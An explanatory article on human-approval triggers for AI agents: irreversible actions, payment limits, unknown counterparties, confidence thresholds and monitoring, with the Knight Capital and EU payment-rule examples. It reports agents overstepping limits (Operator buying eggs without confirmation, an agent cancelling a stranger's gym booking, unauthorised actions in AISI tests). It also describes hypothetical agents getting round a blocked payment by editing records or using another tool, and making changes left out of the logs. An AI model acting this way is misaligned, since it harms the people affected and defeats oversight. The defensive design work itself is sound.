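# When AI agents must stop and wait for human approval: limits, irreversible actions, unknown counterparties and low confidence

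## What an escalation trigger is

An escalation trigger is a condition that stops an AI agent just before it acts and holds the action until a designated person decides on it. An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out steps through software tools, such as paying invoices, sending emails or deleting records. Most steps are routine, and a company would gain little from an agent if staff had to confirm every one. A few are costly or permanent, or go to the wrong party. Triggers are rules for selecting those few for a person to review while the rest go through.

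With escalation triggers, an agent works alone under normal conditions and stops when the software detects a particular sign of risk, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes two other ways to keep a person involved. The agent can ask before every action that might matter, which is slow, or it can act first and show its results afterwards, which helps only if someone can still reverse them.

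### How an agent acts on the world

A language model by itself only produces text. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists what developers add to turn one into an agent. The additions include instructions, memory and tools, the last being programs through which the model can write to a database, control a device or make a payment. When an agent pays an invoice, the steps run roughly like this:

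1. A person sets a goal, for example to pay supplier invoices as they fall due.
2. The software around the model sends it the goal, the text of an invoice and a list of available tools.
3. The model answers with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the payment tool and fills in the amount and the account number.
4. The surrounding software reads the call and runs the tool.
5. The bank moves the money, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses its next step.

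By the end of step 3, nothing outside the agent has changed. The model has produced a request, which the software can still discard. The commit point is the moment just before an action takes effect outside the agent, and here it falls between steps 3 and 4. Working products also put their checks there. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when Claude requests a tool, the software runs the call through a series of checks, each of which can decide whether the call goes ahead or pass it to the next check.

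A check in the wrong place can miss the commit point. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, warns that in a chain of agents, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. Neither check would run on a payment made by an agent in the middle of the chain. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

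At the commit point, the software checks the proposed action against conditions the company has set. If any condition is met, the trigger fires and a pause begins. The action then goes ahead only if the approver, a designated person with the authority to allow, change or refuse it, lets it through. A log entry or an alert, unlike a pause, does not stop the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation in nearly the same way, as an interruption after which execution resumes "only upon that adjudicator's response", though its adjudicator may also be another agent with more authority or an automated workflow. The case for requiring a person rests on a distinction that *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed design for company software, makes between the ability to start an operation and the authority to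 approve it. An agent with a payment tool can start a payment, but the authority to approve it stays with the organisation. In that design, an unanswered request leads to termination or a longer hold.

The approver sees an approval request that gives the exact action, its target, the trigger that fired and the evidence. Designs differ on the details. *Think Before You Act* (2026) calls for the intended action, the rule that fired and the agent's reasoning about whether the action is permissible. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, calls for the reason, the context and the input the agent needs. IMDA advises keeping the request short, making the risk plain and not handing people long logs. It also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, which makes that reasoning the least reliable item in the request. An approver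 judging a payment learns more from the invoice and the account number on file.

### Go ahead, ask, or forbidden

At a commit point, an action can go ahead, pause for human approval, or be blocked even if someone would approve it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has allow, ask and deny rules for these three outcomes. Anthropic specifies that the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. The software, rather than the model, enforces these rules, so instructions to the model can change what it attempts but not what the software permits.

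Products differ in how strictly they forbid an action. In the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, a "managed deny" is absolute, and users cannot re-allow what it covers. The "hard denies" in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) are looser. In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but users can still do so by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the company had trained the agent by launch to ask before a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. Training makes a refusal likely, whereas a correctly written software rule holds even when the model makes a mistake.

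The same limit can be a trigger or a prohibition. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the company's human resources director declares a ceiling for the bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks and logs any action outside the declared bounds. Another company could set the same ceiling but have the agent ask for approval to exceed it.

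*Think Before You Act* departs from this scheme by also escalating categorically prohibited actions to human oversight. Telling someone that an agent attempted a forbidden action is useful, but giving that person an approve button would defeat the purpose of the prohibition, because a tired or deceived approver might press it.

An agent may also attempt an action that no rule mentions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that checks the prohibitions, then the permissions, and sends any action covered by neither to a person. A system that relies on triggers alone lets such actions through. Under the first approach, people get asked about harmless new actions, while the second is safe only if someone has foreseen each danger.

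### An invoice for €4,800

In an invented example, a company's agent makes 1,000 supplier payments a month and may pay up to €5,000 without human approval. It receives a €4,800 invoice from a supplier the company has used for three years, but the invoice lists a new bank account. The transfer would be instant. The agent reports 95% confidence.

The limit on amount does not fire, because the invoice is €200 below it.

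The trigger for unknown counterparties applies here. A counterparty is the person, company, account, website or other agent at the other end of an action. The company knows this supplier well, but it has never paid the account on this invoice, so the account is an unknown counterparty. The invoice could come from an honest supplier that has changed banks or from a thief using the supplier's name.

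The trigger for irreversible actions fires too, since nobody can recall an instant transfer. IMDA lists making payments, permanently deleting data and sending communications as irreversible actions that may call for human approval. Used alone, this trigger would stop every instant payment the agent made, which is one reason to combine triggers with a rule.

That leaves the 95%. *A2H* writes its confidence trigger as a formula: request a human if

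P(next action | current state) < ε

where the left side is the agent's confidence in its next planned action, given everything it has in front of it, and ε is a threshold that someone sets beforehand. With ε at 0.90 the payment passes, and with ε at 0.97 it stops. The arithmetic is trivial, and the trouble is in knowing what the figure measures. The agent may be 95% sure that it has read the invoice correctly, which has no bearing on who owns the account.

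Even if the figure refers to the whole payment, its reliability depends on the agent's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right. A perfectly calibrated agent that reported 95% on all 1,000 payments would get about 50 wrong every month, while a poorly calibrated one might get 5 or 200 wrong. Self-reported confidence does carry some information. When OpenAI ran up to eight attempts at each question of a hard, expert-level exam and kept the answer with the highest stated confidence, the ChatGPT agent's score rose from 41.6 to 44.4. This suggests that the agent can rank its own attempts to some degree, but it doesn't establish that the agent is right in 95 of 100 cases when it reports 95%.

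So two triggers fire, one does not, and one is hard to interpret. If either trigger that fired is enough to stop a payment, the software pauses this one and sends the approver a request showing the €4,800 amount, the new account number beside the old one, and both triggers.

### False holds and missed holds

A trigger can make two kinds of error. A false hold pauses an action that should have gone ahead, such as paying the invoice when the supplier really has changed banks. A missed hold lets through an action that should have been paused, such as paying the invoice when the new account belongs to a thief. Few finance departments would regret the false hold here, because it only delays the payment and takes some of the approver's time, whereas the missed hold loses €4,800.

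AI agents have already failed to stop for approval when working for ordinary users. Futurism reported that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, was supposed to ask for confirmation before important steps such as submitting an order. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler then revealed that it had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. AARP, the American association for older people, later described the agent as having gone "rogue".

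Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose the company lowers its limit from €5,000 to €4,500. The agent now stops at the €4,800 invoice because of its amount alone, but it also stops at every genuine invoice between the two figures. Raising the limit lets genuine invoices through without approval, along with any false ones among them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* measures the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and letting dangerous ones through. The classifier it describes faces the same trade-off as an escalation trigger, but blocks actions where a trigger would ask a person. A fast first filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and let 6.6% of dangerous ones through. When a slower second stage reviewed the actions the first had flagged, the share of harmless actions blocked fell to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous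 ones let through rose to 17%. These are a company's measurements of its own product, and the dangerous set held only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine cases. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the second stage can release flagged actions but cannot catch any that the first stage missed.

The system may not perform the same on payments as on programming commands. If it did, the first filter alone would hold 85 of every 1,000 honest payments, and the full system would hold 4. Of every 100 payments that should be held, the first filter would miss about 7 and the full system about 17.

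Moving a threshold reduces either missed problems or needless stops at the expense of the other, but a trigger based on a more telling fact can reduce both. For example, a check for new accounts catches the €4,800 invoice without stopping honest invoices to accounts the company already pays, which no change to the limit could do.

Too many false holds also wear out the approver. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, but most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone proves little. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task and replaced the command in one prompt with a plainly dangerous one. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published this to support replacing the prompts with its classifier, and people have less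 to lose in a test than on their own projects. Still, one would expect people to become less careful after answering the same question many times. A reflexive approval is not strictly a missed hold, because the agent did pause, but the bad payment still goes through. Past some point, a company that adds triggers to stop more bad payments may end up approving more of them.

Limits on amount, number and scope stop an action that is larger, more frequent or wider in reach than the agent may take alone. A trigger for irreversible actions fires when no one could undo the action afterwards, even if it is a very small payment. The trigger for unknown counterparties fires when the company's own records show no history with the other party or account. A trigger for low confidence or missing information fires when the agent's confidence estimate falls below a set level, or when it lacks a fact that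 the decision depends on.

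## Why a log entry or an alert is not enough

Software that detects the new bank account on the €4,800 invoice can write a log entry, which nobody has to read. It can send an alert, which asks for a person's attention while the process continues. Or it can pause the payment until an approver decides. With an instant transfer, the money leaves in the first two cases. A company that already logs and alerts may underestimate what a pause would add, because the detection is equally good in all three cases.

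| | Log entry | Alert | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the action already happened? | Usually | Often, or it happens while the message is on its way | No |
| Who must respond? | Nobody | Whoever receives the message, though nothing waits for them | The approver |
| What happens if nobody responds? | The payment stands | The payment goes ahead | The payment does not happen |
| What does the record prove? | That the software recorded an event | That the software sent a message, and perhaps that someone opened it | Who decided, on what evidence, and that the decision came before the payment |

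The row about silence matters most because people miss messages for ordinary reasons, such as a meeting or a full inbox. If the new account belongs to a thief, a missed alert costs the company €4,800, whereas a missed approval request only delays the payment because the agent has paused.

### Acting if approved, acting unless vetoed

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) drew this distinction in a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In the wording given by SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, a level 5 computer carries out its recommendation "when and if the human approves". At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and always informs the person, and at level 8 it informs the person only on request. A pause is level 5, an alert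 sent after the action is level 7, and a log entry is close to level 8.

At Level 6, the software acts unless someone objects in time, which is easy to mistake for a pause. Suppose it emails the finance manager at 14:00 to say that the €4,800 payment will go out at 14:10 unless she objects. She gets the same evidence as under a pause and can stop the payment, but if she is in a meeting until 14:30, the payment goes out. A pause that ends in automatic approval after a timeout works the same way, whatever the product calls it.

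Shneiderman (2020) objects to the whole scale because it puts human control and automation at opposite ends of one line. He proposes treating them as separate dimensions, so that a system can have a lot of both. An invoice agent, for example, can read, match and prepare every invoice by itself while a person keeps control of the risky payments. The difference between levels 5 and 6 remains, though, because someone still has to choose what happens when the manager doesn't answer.

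### How quickly someone must respond

An alert can prevent harm only if

detection time + reading time + response time < time until the harm

where all the times run from the moment something goes wrong. Response time includes working out what has happened and stopping it. For a single instant transfer, the right-hand side is a few seconds at most, and no finance department can meet that.

When an agent makes many payments in a row, an alert can still give someone time to stop the later ones. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying from a corrupted list of bank accounts, at one payment every two seconds. The software detects the fault immediately and sends an alert, which someone reads after five minutes. By then the agent has made 150 payments, worth up to €750,000 with a limit of €5,000 each. If the reader needs two more minutes to find the cause and switch off the agent, another 60 payments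 go out. At this pace the agent would finish the month's 1,000 payments in just over 33 minutes.

The software already detects the fault at once and the delay comes from people, so better detection would hardly help. The company can instead give people more time to respond, for example by sending payments in a batch at the end of the day, or by alerting before anything has gone wrong. Chemical plants use early warning. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, advises setting alarm levels so that operators have time to respond before the plant's condition escalates. CENELEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023), the European edition of an international standard, has separate clauses on detecting, diagnosing and responding, and another on the "allowable response time". Early warning works for a tank because it fills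 slowly. An agent's spending may also climb slowly towards a monthly budget, but there is no such warning before an agent pays a fraudulent invoice.

If the agent has to pause, the payment can't go through and cause harm until someone approves it, so a slow answer only delays the payment.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in one morning, although its own systems had been sending warnings since before the market opened. Its trading software had no language model in it, but the failure shows what happens when software can act much faster than people can respond. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement document, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

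Knight used an automated router that filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges until the full amount was filled. In 2003 the firm stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when a customer's order had been filled, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and on the eighth server, which still had the old code, the flag still switched it on.

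Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them, so in practice they served as log entries.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, resulting in over 4 million completed trades. Some accounts, including Finance Magnates' *A costly error Knight Capital to pay 12 million to SEC*, give 4 million as the number of orders. Either count averages more than a thousand per second.

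The first email arrived 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, which may well have been enough time for someone to read it and find the faulty server. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the losses. After the opening, better alerts would have helped much less. Senior staff did see large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts, but the router kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

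That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The router left the firm with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion in unwanted sales. If those positions had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. The monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits and sent no automatic alerts. It also ran late when trading was heavy.

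The unread emails were one failure among many. According to the SEC, Knight also:

- had no adequate check immediately before orders left the router, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones;
- had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved, and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect it;
- did not require a second technician to check the installation of new code;
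- reviewed the controls it already had without properly asking which ones were missing.

The case doesn't show that human approval alone would have saved the firm, because nobody could have approved orders one by one at that speed. A suitable pause would have stopped the whole router when it crossed the limit and kept it stopped until someone authorised a restart. Knight broke the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders from entering the market. It settled for $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under that rule (SEC, 2013).

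### Alarms and interlocks

In process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases in industrial plants, alarms warn the operator, while interlocks are barriers that act on the equipment itself. ISA-18.2, an American standard, defines an alarm as a signal that tells the operator about a fault or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". An event recorded in a database without reaching the operator is therefore not an alarm, as exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* points out. One meaning of "interlock" in the glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) is a switch that prevents equipment from operating while a hazard exists. HSE's *Control systems* lists alarms separately from protection, which covers interlocks, automatic trips and emergency shutdown.

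Like an interlock, a pause blocks the action by default. A typical interlock releases when a physical condition changes, such as a guard closing, while a pause ends when a person decides whether to approve the action.

Plant designers also estimate how far they can rely on an alarm. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) reproduces figures from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants. In those figures, an operator's response to an alarm fails about one time in 10, and a person under stress fails with a probability between 0.5 and 1. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* similarly credits a basic alarm with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. These are planning assumptions for trained plant operators, and finance staff reading email may do better or worse. AIChE's *Plug holes Swiss cheese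 model* adds that the one-in-ten figure assumes a simple, well-documented action and a clear indication that someone needs to take it, whereas an email headed "unusual supplier activity" doesn't specify an action or make clear that one is needed.

Fialkowski and colleagues write that as the share of false alarms rises from zero towards 50%, operators lose confidence and their response falls towards zero. An automatic safety function that trips unnecessarily is a nuisance, but it remains just as likely to work the next time. Most suppliers who change banks are presumably honest, so most warnings from the new-account check would be false. If those warnings were only alerts, staff would soon have reason to ignore them. A pause would still hold the payment, although a tired approver might approve it without checking.

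Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, states that major hazard safety must not depend on a person's response to an alarm. This also seems to me a sound engineering principle for a company's largest or least recoverable payments, even though the stakes are money and not lives.

### Pages, tickets and logs

Engineers who keep online services running draw different distinctions, based on urgency. *Tenets of SRE* (Treynor Sloss, 2017) describes Google's approach to this work, which Google calls site reliability engineering. An alert means that a person must act immediately, and a ticket means that a person must act but can take a few days without damage resulting. Nobody is expected to read a log unless something else prompts them to. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* uses "alert" more broadly, for any notification that a person should read, and calls the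 urgent kind a page because it goes to a pager.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* notes that email alerts are "rarely read or acted on". It describes a team working on Bigtable, a Google database, that received so many alerts that it often missed the problems affecting users. The team switched off its email alerts as part of the remedy. Google's Treynor Sloss calls a system "fundamentally flawed" if it relies on someone reading an email and deciding whether to act. He wants software to interpret the signals and notify people only when they need to do something.

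Companies can borrow these habits for their agents, with one reservation. Pages, tickets and logs all leave the service running, which makes sense for a website because its engineers are trying to avoid interruptions. But an invoice agent can usually hold one payment for an hour with little damage, while the other 999 continue.

### When the agent carries on after an exception

Logging an exception is riskier with an AI agent than with a simple program, because the agent can try another way to complete the task. A payment program that encounters an unknown account might record an error and move on to the next invoice. An agent returns the error to its model, which is still tasked with paying the invoice and selects another step.

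Suppose the payment tool rejects the €4,800 transfer with the message "account not on file". The agent might repeat the call or find another payment tool that lacks this check. It might also use its access to the supplier database to add the new account, then retry the payment, which would now succeed. It could do this without intending to evade the check, since updating an outdated record is often the right way to fix an error.

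The next morning, the log contains an exception followed by a successful payment, which looks like a problem that the agent solved. Google mentions a related problem, failures "masked by retries", which engineers can find only by looking inside a system. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by a technology executive at Extreme Networks, describes a hypothetical agent that repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. A person reads the logs in the morning and assumes all is well. But during the repair the agent made three other changes, each broader than intended, that do not appear in the logs.

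A pause can fail in the same way if it covers only one tool call. The software needs to block every route to paying that invoice, including a different payment tool or a change to the supplier's bank details. Otherwise the agent may pay the invoice another way while the approver is still considering the first request.

### When a log is enough

One objection to requiring approval is that pauses cause delay. Treynor Sloss says, "Humans add latency," and argues that a system that avoids the need for human intervention will be available more of the time, even if it fails more often. The executive in TechRadar argues that people should review outcomes instead of every action, partly because approval can become just a click.

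Both have a valid point, which applies most strongly to pausing everything. If an approver spends three minutes on each payment, reviewing all 1,000 takes 50 hours a month. If only 20 payments go to new accounts, reviewing those takes one hour. Treynor Sloss's preference for automation also depends on Google's ability to introduce a change gradually, detect problems quickly and roll the change back, and a company cannot roll back an instant transfer.

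Logging with later review is enough when each mistake does little harm, someone can fully reverse it, and reviews happen often enough to catch mistakes before the harm builds up. Suppose an agent assigns 1,000 invoices a month to departments in the company's accounts, and correcting a wrong assignment takes a minute. Even if every assignment were wrong, a month-end review could fix them all in about 17 hours, and no money would have left the company. Stopping the agent for each uncertain assignment would probably take more time than it saved.

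All of these conditions have to hold. If an agent sets the wrong price in an online shop, anyone can correct it in seconds, but hundreds of customers may order before someone notices. Deleting an old backup may do no visible harm for a year, and by then nobody can restore it. "Cheap" also has to cover every mistake the agent could make before the next review, since a €2 error repeated 10,000 times costs €20,000.

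The review needs an owner and a date. By Treynor Sloss's definition, nobody reads a log without a reason to, so a company that plans to correct mistakes later is relying on a ticket to prompt the review and on the log for evidence.

### Why a pause still needs both

If the agent paused without sending an alert, nobody would know the €4,800 payment was waiting until the supplier rang to complain. The approver needs a message, and it should require action, because people are most likely to answer messages that do. It can be slower than an alert about a payment already on its way, because if the approver reads it after five minutes, the payment is only five minutes late.

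IBM describes a design, developed with the security companies Yubico and Auth0, that holds an action, messages a person for approval and records the decision. For a high-risk action, such as a $500,000 transfer to a supplier, the software sends the details to an authorised person through a separate channel. For the highest-risk actions, that person must also touch a physical security key, which creates cryptographic proof that they were present. IBM argues that approval must be enforced in this way, "not simply recorded in logs after the fact". The companies sell the components, so they have an interest in making the requirement sound strict, but approval should be enforced and not only logged even where the special hardware isn't used.

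The touch of a key proves that someone authorised the transfer, but not that they compared the account numbers. The log should therefore keep the approval request exactly as the approver saw it, along with the decision and the time. If the €4,800 turns out to have gone to a thief, the company can then check whether the request showed the old account number beside the new one, and decide whether to fix the request or the way its staff review it.

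## Limits on amount, number and scope

A limit triggers a pause when a quantity the software can measure exceeds a value someone set beforehand. The software compares the amount in the tool call with the invoice agent's €5,000 limit, so a payment of €5,000.01 pauses. The check involves no judgement about the supplier or the invoice, and anyone can test it with one payment just below the limit and one just above it.

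Companies can limit other quantities in the same way. An agent might delete up to 20 customer records, or email up to 50 people, before it has to ask. The software must count the records or people affected rather than the commands, because one deletion command with a faulty filter can empty a whole table, and one email to a mailing list can reach every customer. Computing cost needs a limit too. An agent that uses a service that charges 2 cents per call, and retries every second, spends €72 an hour, or €1,728 a day.

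A scope limit restricts where an agent can act without approval. A programming agent might write freely in its assigned folder but ask before writing anywhere else. The software has to work out where a file path really leads before checking it against the limit, because a path can start inside the folder and lead out of it.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a scope limit for agents on shared scientific computers. Each agent runs under its user's identity, so the computer blocks anything the user could not do personally. The user can also require approval for actions that change something. These mechanisms worked as designed in the paper's case studies. But limiting an agent to its user's permissions still leaves it broad access, because most people can reach far more files than any one task needs.

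### Why a limit per action is not enough

Suppose the company owes a supplier €14,400 and the agent pays it as three transfers of €4,800. Each is €200 below the limit, so all three go through. The agent may split the payment without trying to evade the limit, because three smaller transfers settle the debt just as well if a single transfer of €14,400 gets stuck.

To catch this, the software has to consider the agent's earlier actions as well as the one in front of it.

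| Type of limit | When it fires | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One action is larger than the limit | A payment above €5,000 |
| Cumulative | The action would take a running total past the limit | More than €10,000 to one payee in a day |
| Count | The action would take the number of actions since the last reset past the limit | A sixth payment to one payee since a person last approved one |
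| Rate | The action would be one too many within a short, moving period | A 21st payment within ten minutes |

The cumulative limit fires when

total so far + proposed payment > limit

The first transfer brings the day's total for this payee to €4,800, and the second brings it to €9,600. The third would bring it to €14,400, which is over the limit, so the agent waits for human approval before making it.

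By then the company has sent €9,600, so pausing helps little if the debt was fictitious. The company could instead apply its €5,000 limit to the whole debt, which would pause the first transfer. That works only if the software can tell that the three transfers belong together, probably from an invoice number that the agent itself fills in. The cumulative limit is a more reliable backstop because it depends on the payee's account number, which must be correct for the money to arrive.

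A rate limit restricts how quickly an agent can act. In the earlier example of a corrupted list of bank accounts, the agent made a payment every two seconds and sent 150 before anyone read the alert. A limit of 20 payments in ten minutes would stop it after about 40 seconds. At €5,000 each, the most it could send would fall from €750,000 to €100,000.

The period over which payments are totalled also matters. If "per day" means the calendar day, the agent can send two transfers at 23:55 and the third at 00:05, and neither day's total passes €10,000. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this, but an agent that sends the same payee €9,600 every working day still pays out €192,000 in a month of 20 working days without stopping for approval. A total that resets only when a person approves a payment would stop the agent on the second day.

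A limit on a total must also specify whose actions count toward it. A bank asked the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, whether an account holder and the other people authorised to use the account share one allowance or have one each, and whether card payments and transfers count together (*Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*). Giving each agent its own €10,000 allowance would be a mistake, because three agents could then send one payee €30,000 in a day.

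### The EU rules on small payments

European payment law has combined these types of limit for years. Banks in the EU must normally apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments. The payer proves their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the payer must also see the amount and the payee. A company's approver has to consider more than the payer's identity, but in both cases the payment waits for a person.

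*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip customer authentication for small payments. Under Article 16, an online payment qualifies if it is no more than €30 and the payer's previous online payments since the last authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Article 11 sets similar limits for contactless payments in shops, with €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments in a row.

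Whether a series of payments reaches the total or the count limit first depends on the size of the payments. If someone makes €30 payments online, the €100 total allows four without authentication, and the bank must authenticate the fifth because the previous ones come to €120. The count allows six, worth €180. With €2 payments, the total allows 51 in a row, while the count still allows six. A bank needs to apply only one of the two limits, but a company can apply both to its agent.

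Article 16 counts only *previous* payments, so someone who has already spent exactly €100 can spend another €30 without authentication. This hardly matters for small purchases, but if the invoice company copied the wording for its €10,000 limit, the third transfer would go through because the previous two total only €9,600. To enforce its limit, the company has to include the proposed payment in the sum.

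These figures still apply, although the EU is replacing the law behind them. The agreed text of the new Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) sets no new euro amounts for these exemptions. It lets regulators base exemptions on fraud risk, amount, recurrence, payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer, and gives the EBA a year from the law's entry into force to draft the details. The European Parliament's vote is provisionally scheduled for 14 December 2026, and most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Britain kept the same structure but set its limits at £25 per payment and either £85 in total or five payments, according to *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021) from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator.

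### Choosing the number

A company can start by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it would prevent. On average, reviewing a payment is worthwhile if

p × d × a > c

where *a* is the amount, *p* is the chance that the payment is wrong and the money unrecoverable, *d* is the share of wrong payments that the approver catches, and *c* is the cost of the review.

Suppose a review takes three minutes of someone's time at €40 an hour, so it costs €2. If one payment in 2,000 is wrong and the approver catches 80% of the errors, reviewing saves more than it costs for payments above €5,000. If one payment in 500 is wrong, that threshold drops to €1,250.

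The right limit also depends heavily on how reliably the approver catches bad requests. The testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If an approver did no better with payments, a review would be worth its cost only above about €23,500. In that case, a clearer approval request would probably help more than a lower limit.

The company can then use its past payments to estimate how much work each limit would create. This example uses an invented distribution of the agent's 1,000 monthly payments. The last column shows the minimum error rate at which reviewing the smallest held payment is worth the €2 it costs.

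| Limit | Payments held per month | Approver's time | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 300 | 15 hours | 1 in 400 |
| €2,500 | 120 | 6 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| €4,500 | 62 | 3 hours 6 minutes | 1 in 1,800 |
| €5,000 | 50 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1 in 2,000 |
| €10,000 | 15 | 45 minutes | 1 in 4,000 |

Lowering the limit from €5,000 to €4,500 adds 12 reviews a month, which take 36 minutes. Lowering it to €1,000 adds 250 reviews, which take 12.5 hours. Raising it to €10,000 saves 1 hour 45 minutes a month but doubles the largest payment the agent can send without approval.

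If the limit is set directly from such a table, for example to hold the largest 5% of payments, the approver's workload can be predicted fairly well, but not how many of the other 95% are wrong. Past payments may also be a poor guide to future fraud. A thief who knows or guesses the limit will send an invoice for slightly less, so the error rate just below the limit will be higher than the average.

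Another weakness of the formula is that it treats one loss of €50,000 as equal to ten losses of €5,000. A small company might survive the ten smaller losses if they were spread over several years, but not the single large one. The company therefore also has to consider how much it could lose at once.

Suppose the company can afford to lose €20,000 in a day. The 950 payments within the €5,000 limit come to about €800,000 a month, or €40,000 per working day. A daily limit of €20,000 on the agent's total payments would stop it around midday on an ordinary day. A limit of €60,000 would seldom stop it, but would allow a loss three times what the company can afford.

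The narrower limits fit better here. With a limit of €10,000 per payee per day, a thief using one account can take at most half of the bearable loss in a day. If a corrupted list sends money to many wrong accounts, the rate limit stops the agent after 20 payments, or about €17,000 at the average payment size. Those 20 payments could still total €100,000 in the worst case, so a cautious company might set the limit at 10.

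The rate limit can also hold legitimate payments. If the company sends payments in a daily batch, as suggested earlier, 50 legitimate payments arrive together and trigger the limit every evening. The company could instead have a person approve the whole batch. The European Commission rules allow this by tying one authentication to the batch total and the specified payees. The payer would then see three transfers of €4,800 as part of a larger sum, but might not notice the €14,400 among 47 other payments unless the request grouped them by payee.

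Limits also need revising as evidence comes in. Article 18 of the same rules lets banks skip authentication for larger online payments that they assess as low risk, if their fraud rate is low enough. The rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type, measured over 90 days. A bank whose rate is too high for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption for that range of amounts. It may resume once its rate has been at or below the permitted level for one quarter.

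A single company could borrow the idea but would have far less data. The invoice agent sends about €2.4 million a quarter without approval, so losing one payment of €4,800 to fraud would raise its fraud rate from zero to 0.2%. The company would learn more about whether its limit is at the right level from the payments that approvers refused and those they found harmless.

### Where the check has to sit

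If a limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the model has to apply it, often without the information it needs. To enforce a limit of €10,000 per payee per day, it would need data on payments made by staff, by other agents and by itself in earlier sessions. The payment system records all of these payments.

Even the payment system can get the sum wrong if it checks two payments at once. Suppose a payee has received €4,800 today and two more transfers of €4,800 arrive together. The system adds each transfer to the same starting total and gets €9,600, which is within the limit, so both pass and the real total becomes €14,400. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the amount of one payment before it checks the next.

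A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, describes a gym whose booking system did not enforce the gym's own rules. A man in Melbourne asked his AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent found that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent could not undo the cancellation. The commentary compares this to a brokerage that shows order limits on the screen but does not enforce them, when its servers should reject any order over the limit.

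The same commentary reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The tests were designed to provoke such actions, so the figures don't show how often agents take them at work. They are still a good reason to put the limit where the agent cannot alter it.

The check must also apply to the payment that is sent. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI and binding it to the exact amount, recipient and account. Otherwise an agent could get a payment of €4,800 through the check and then send €48,000. Similarly, under EU law, any change to the amount or payee invalidates the payer's authentication code.

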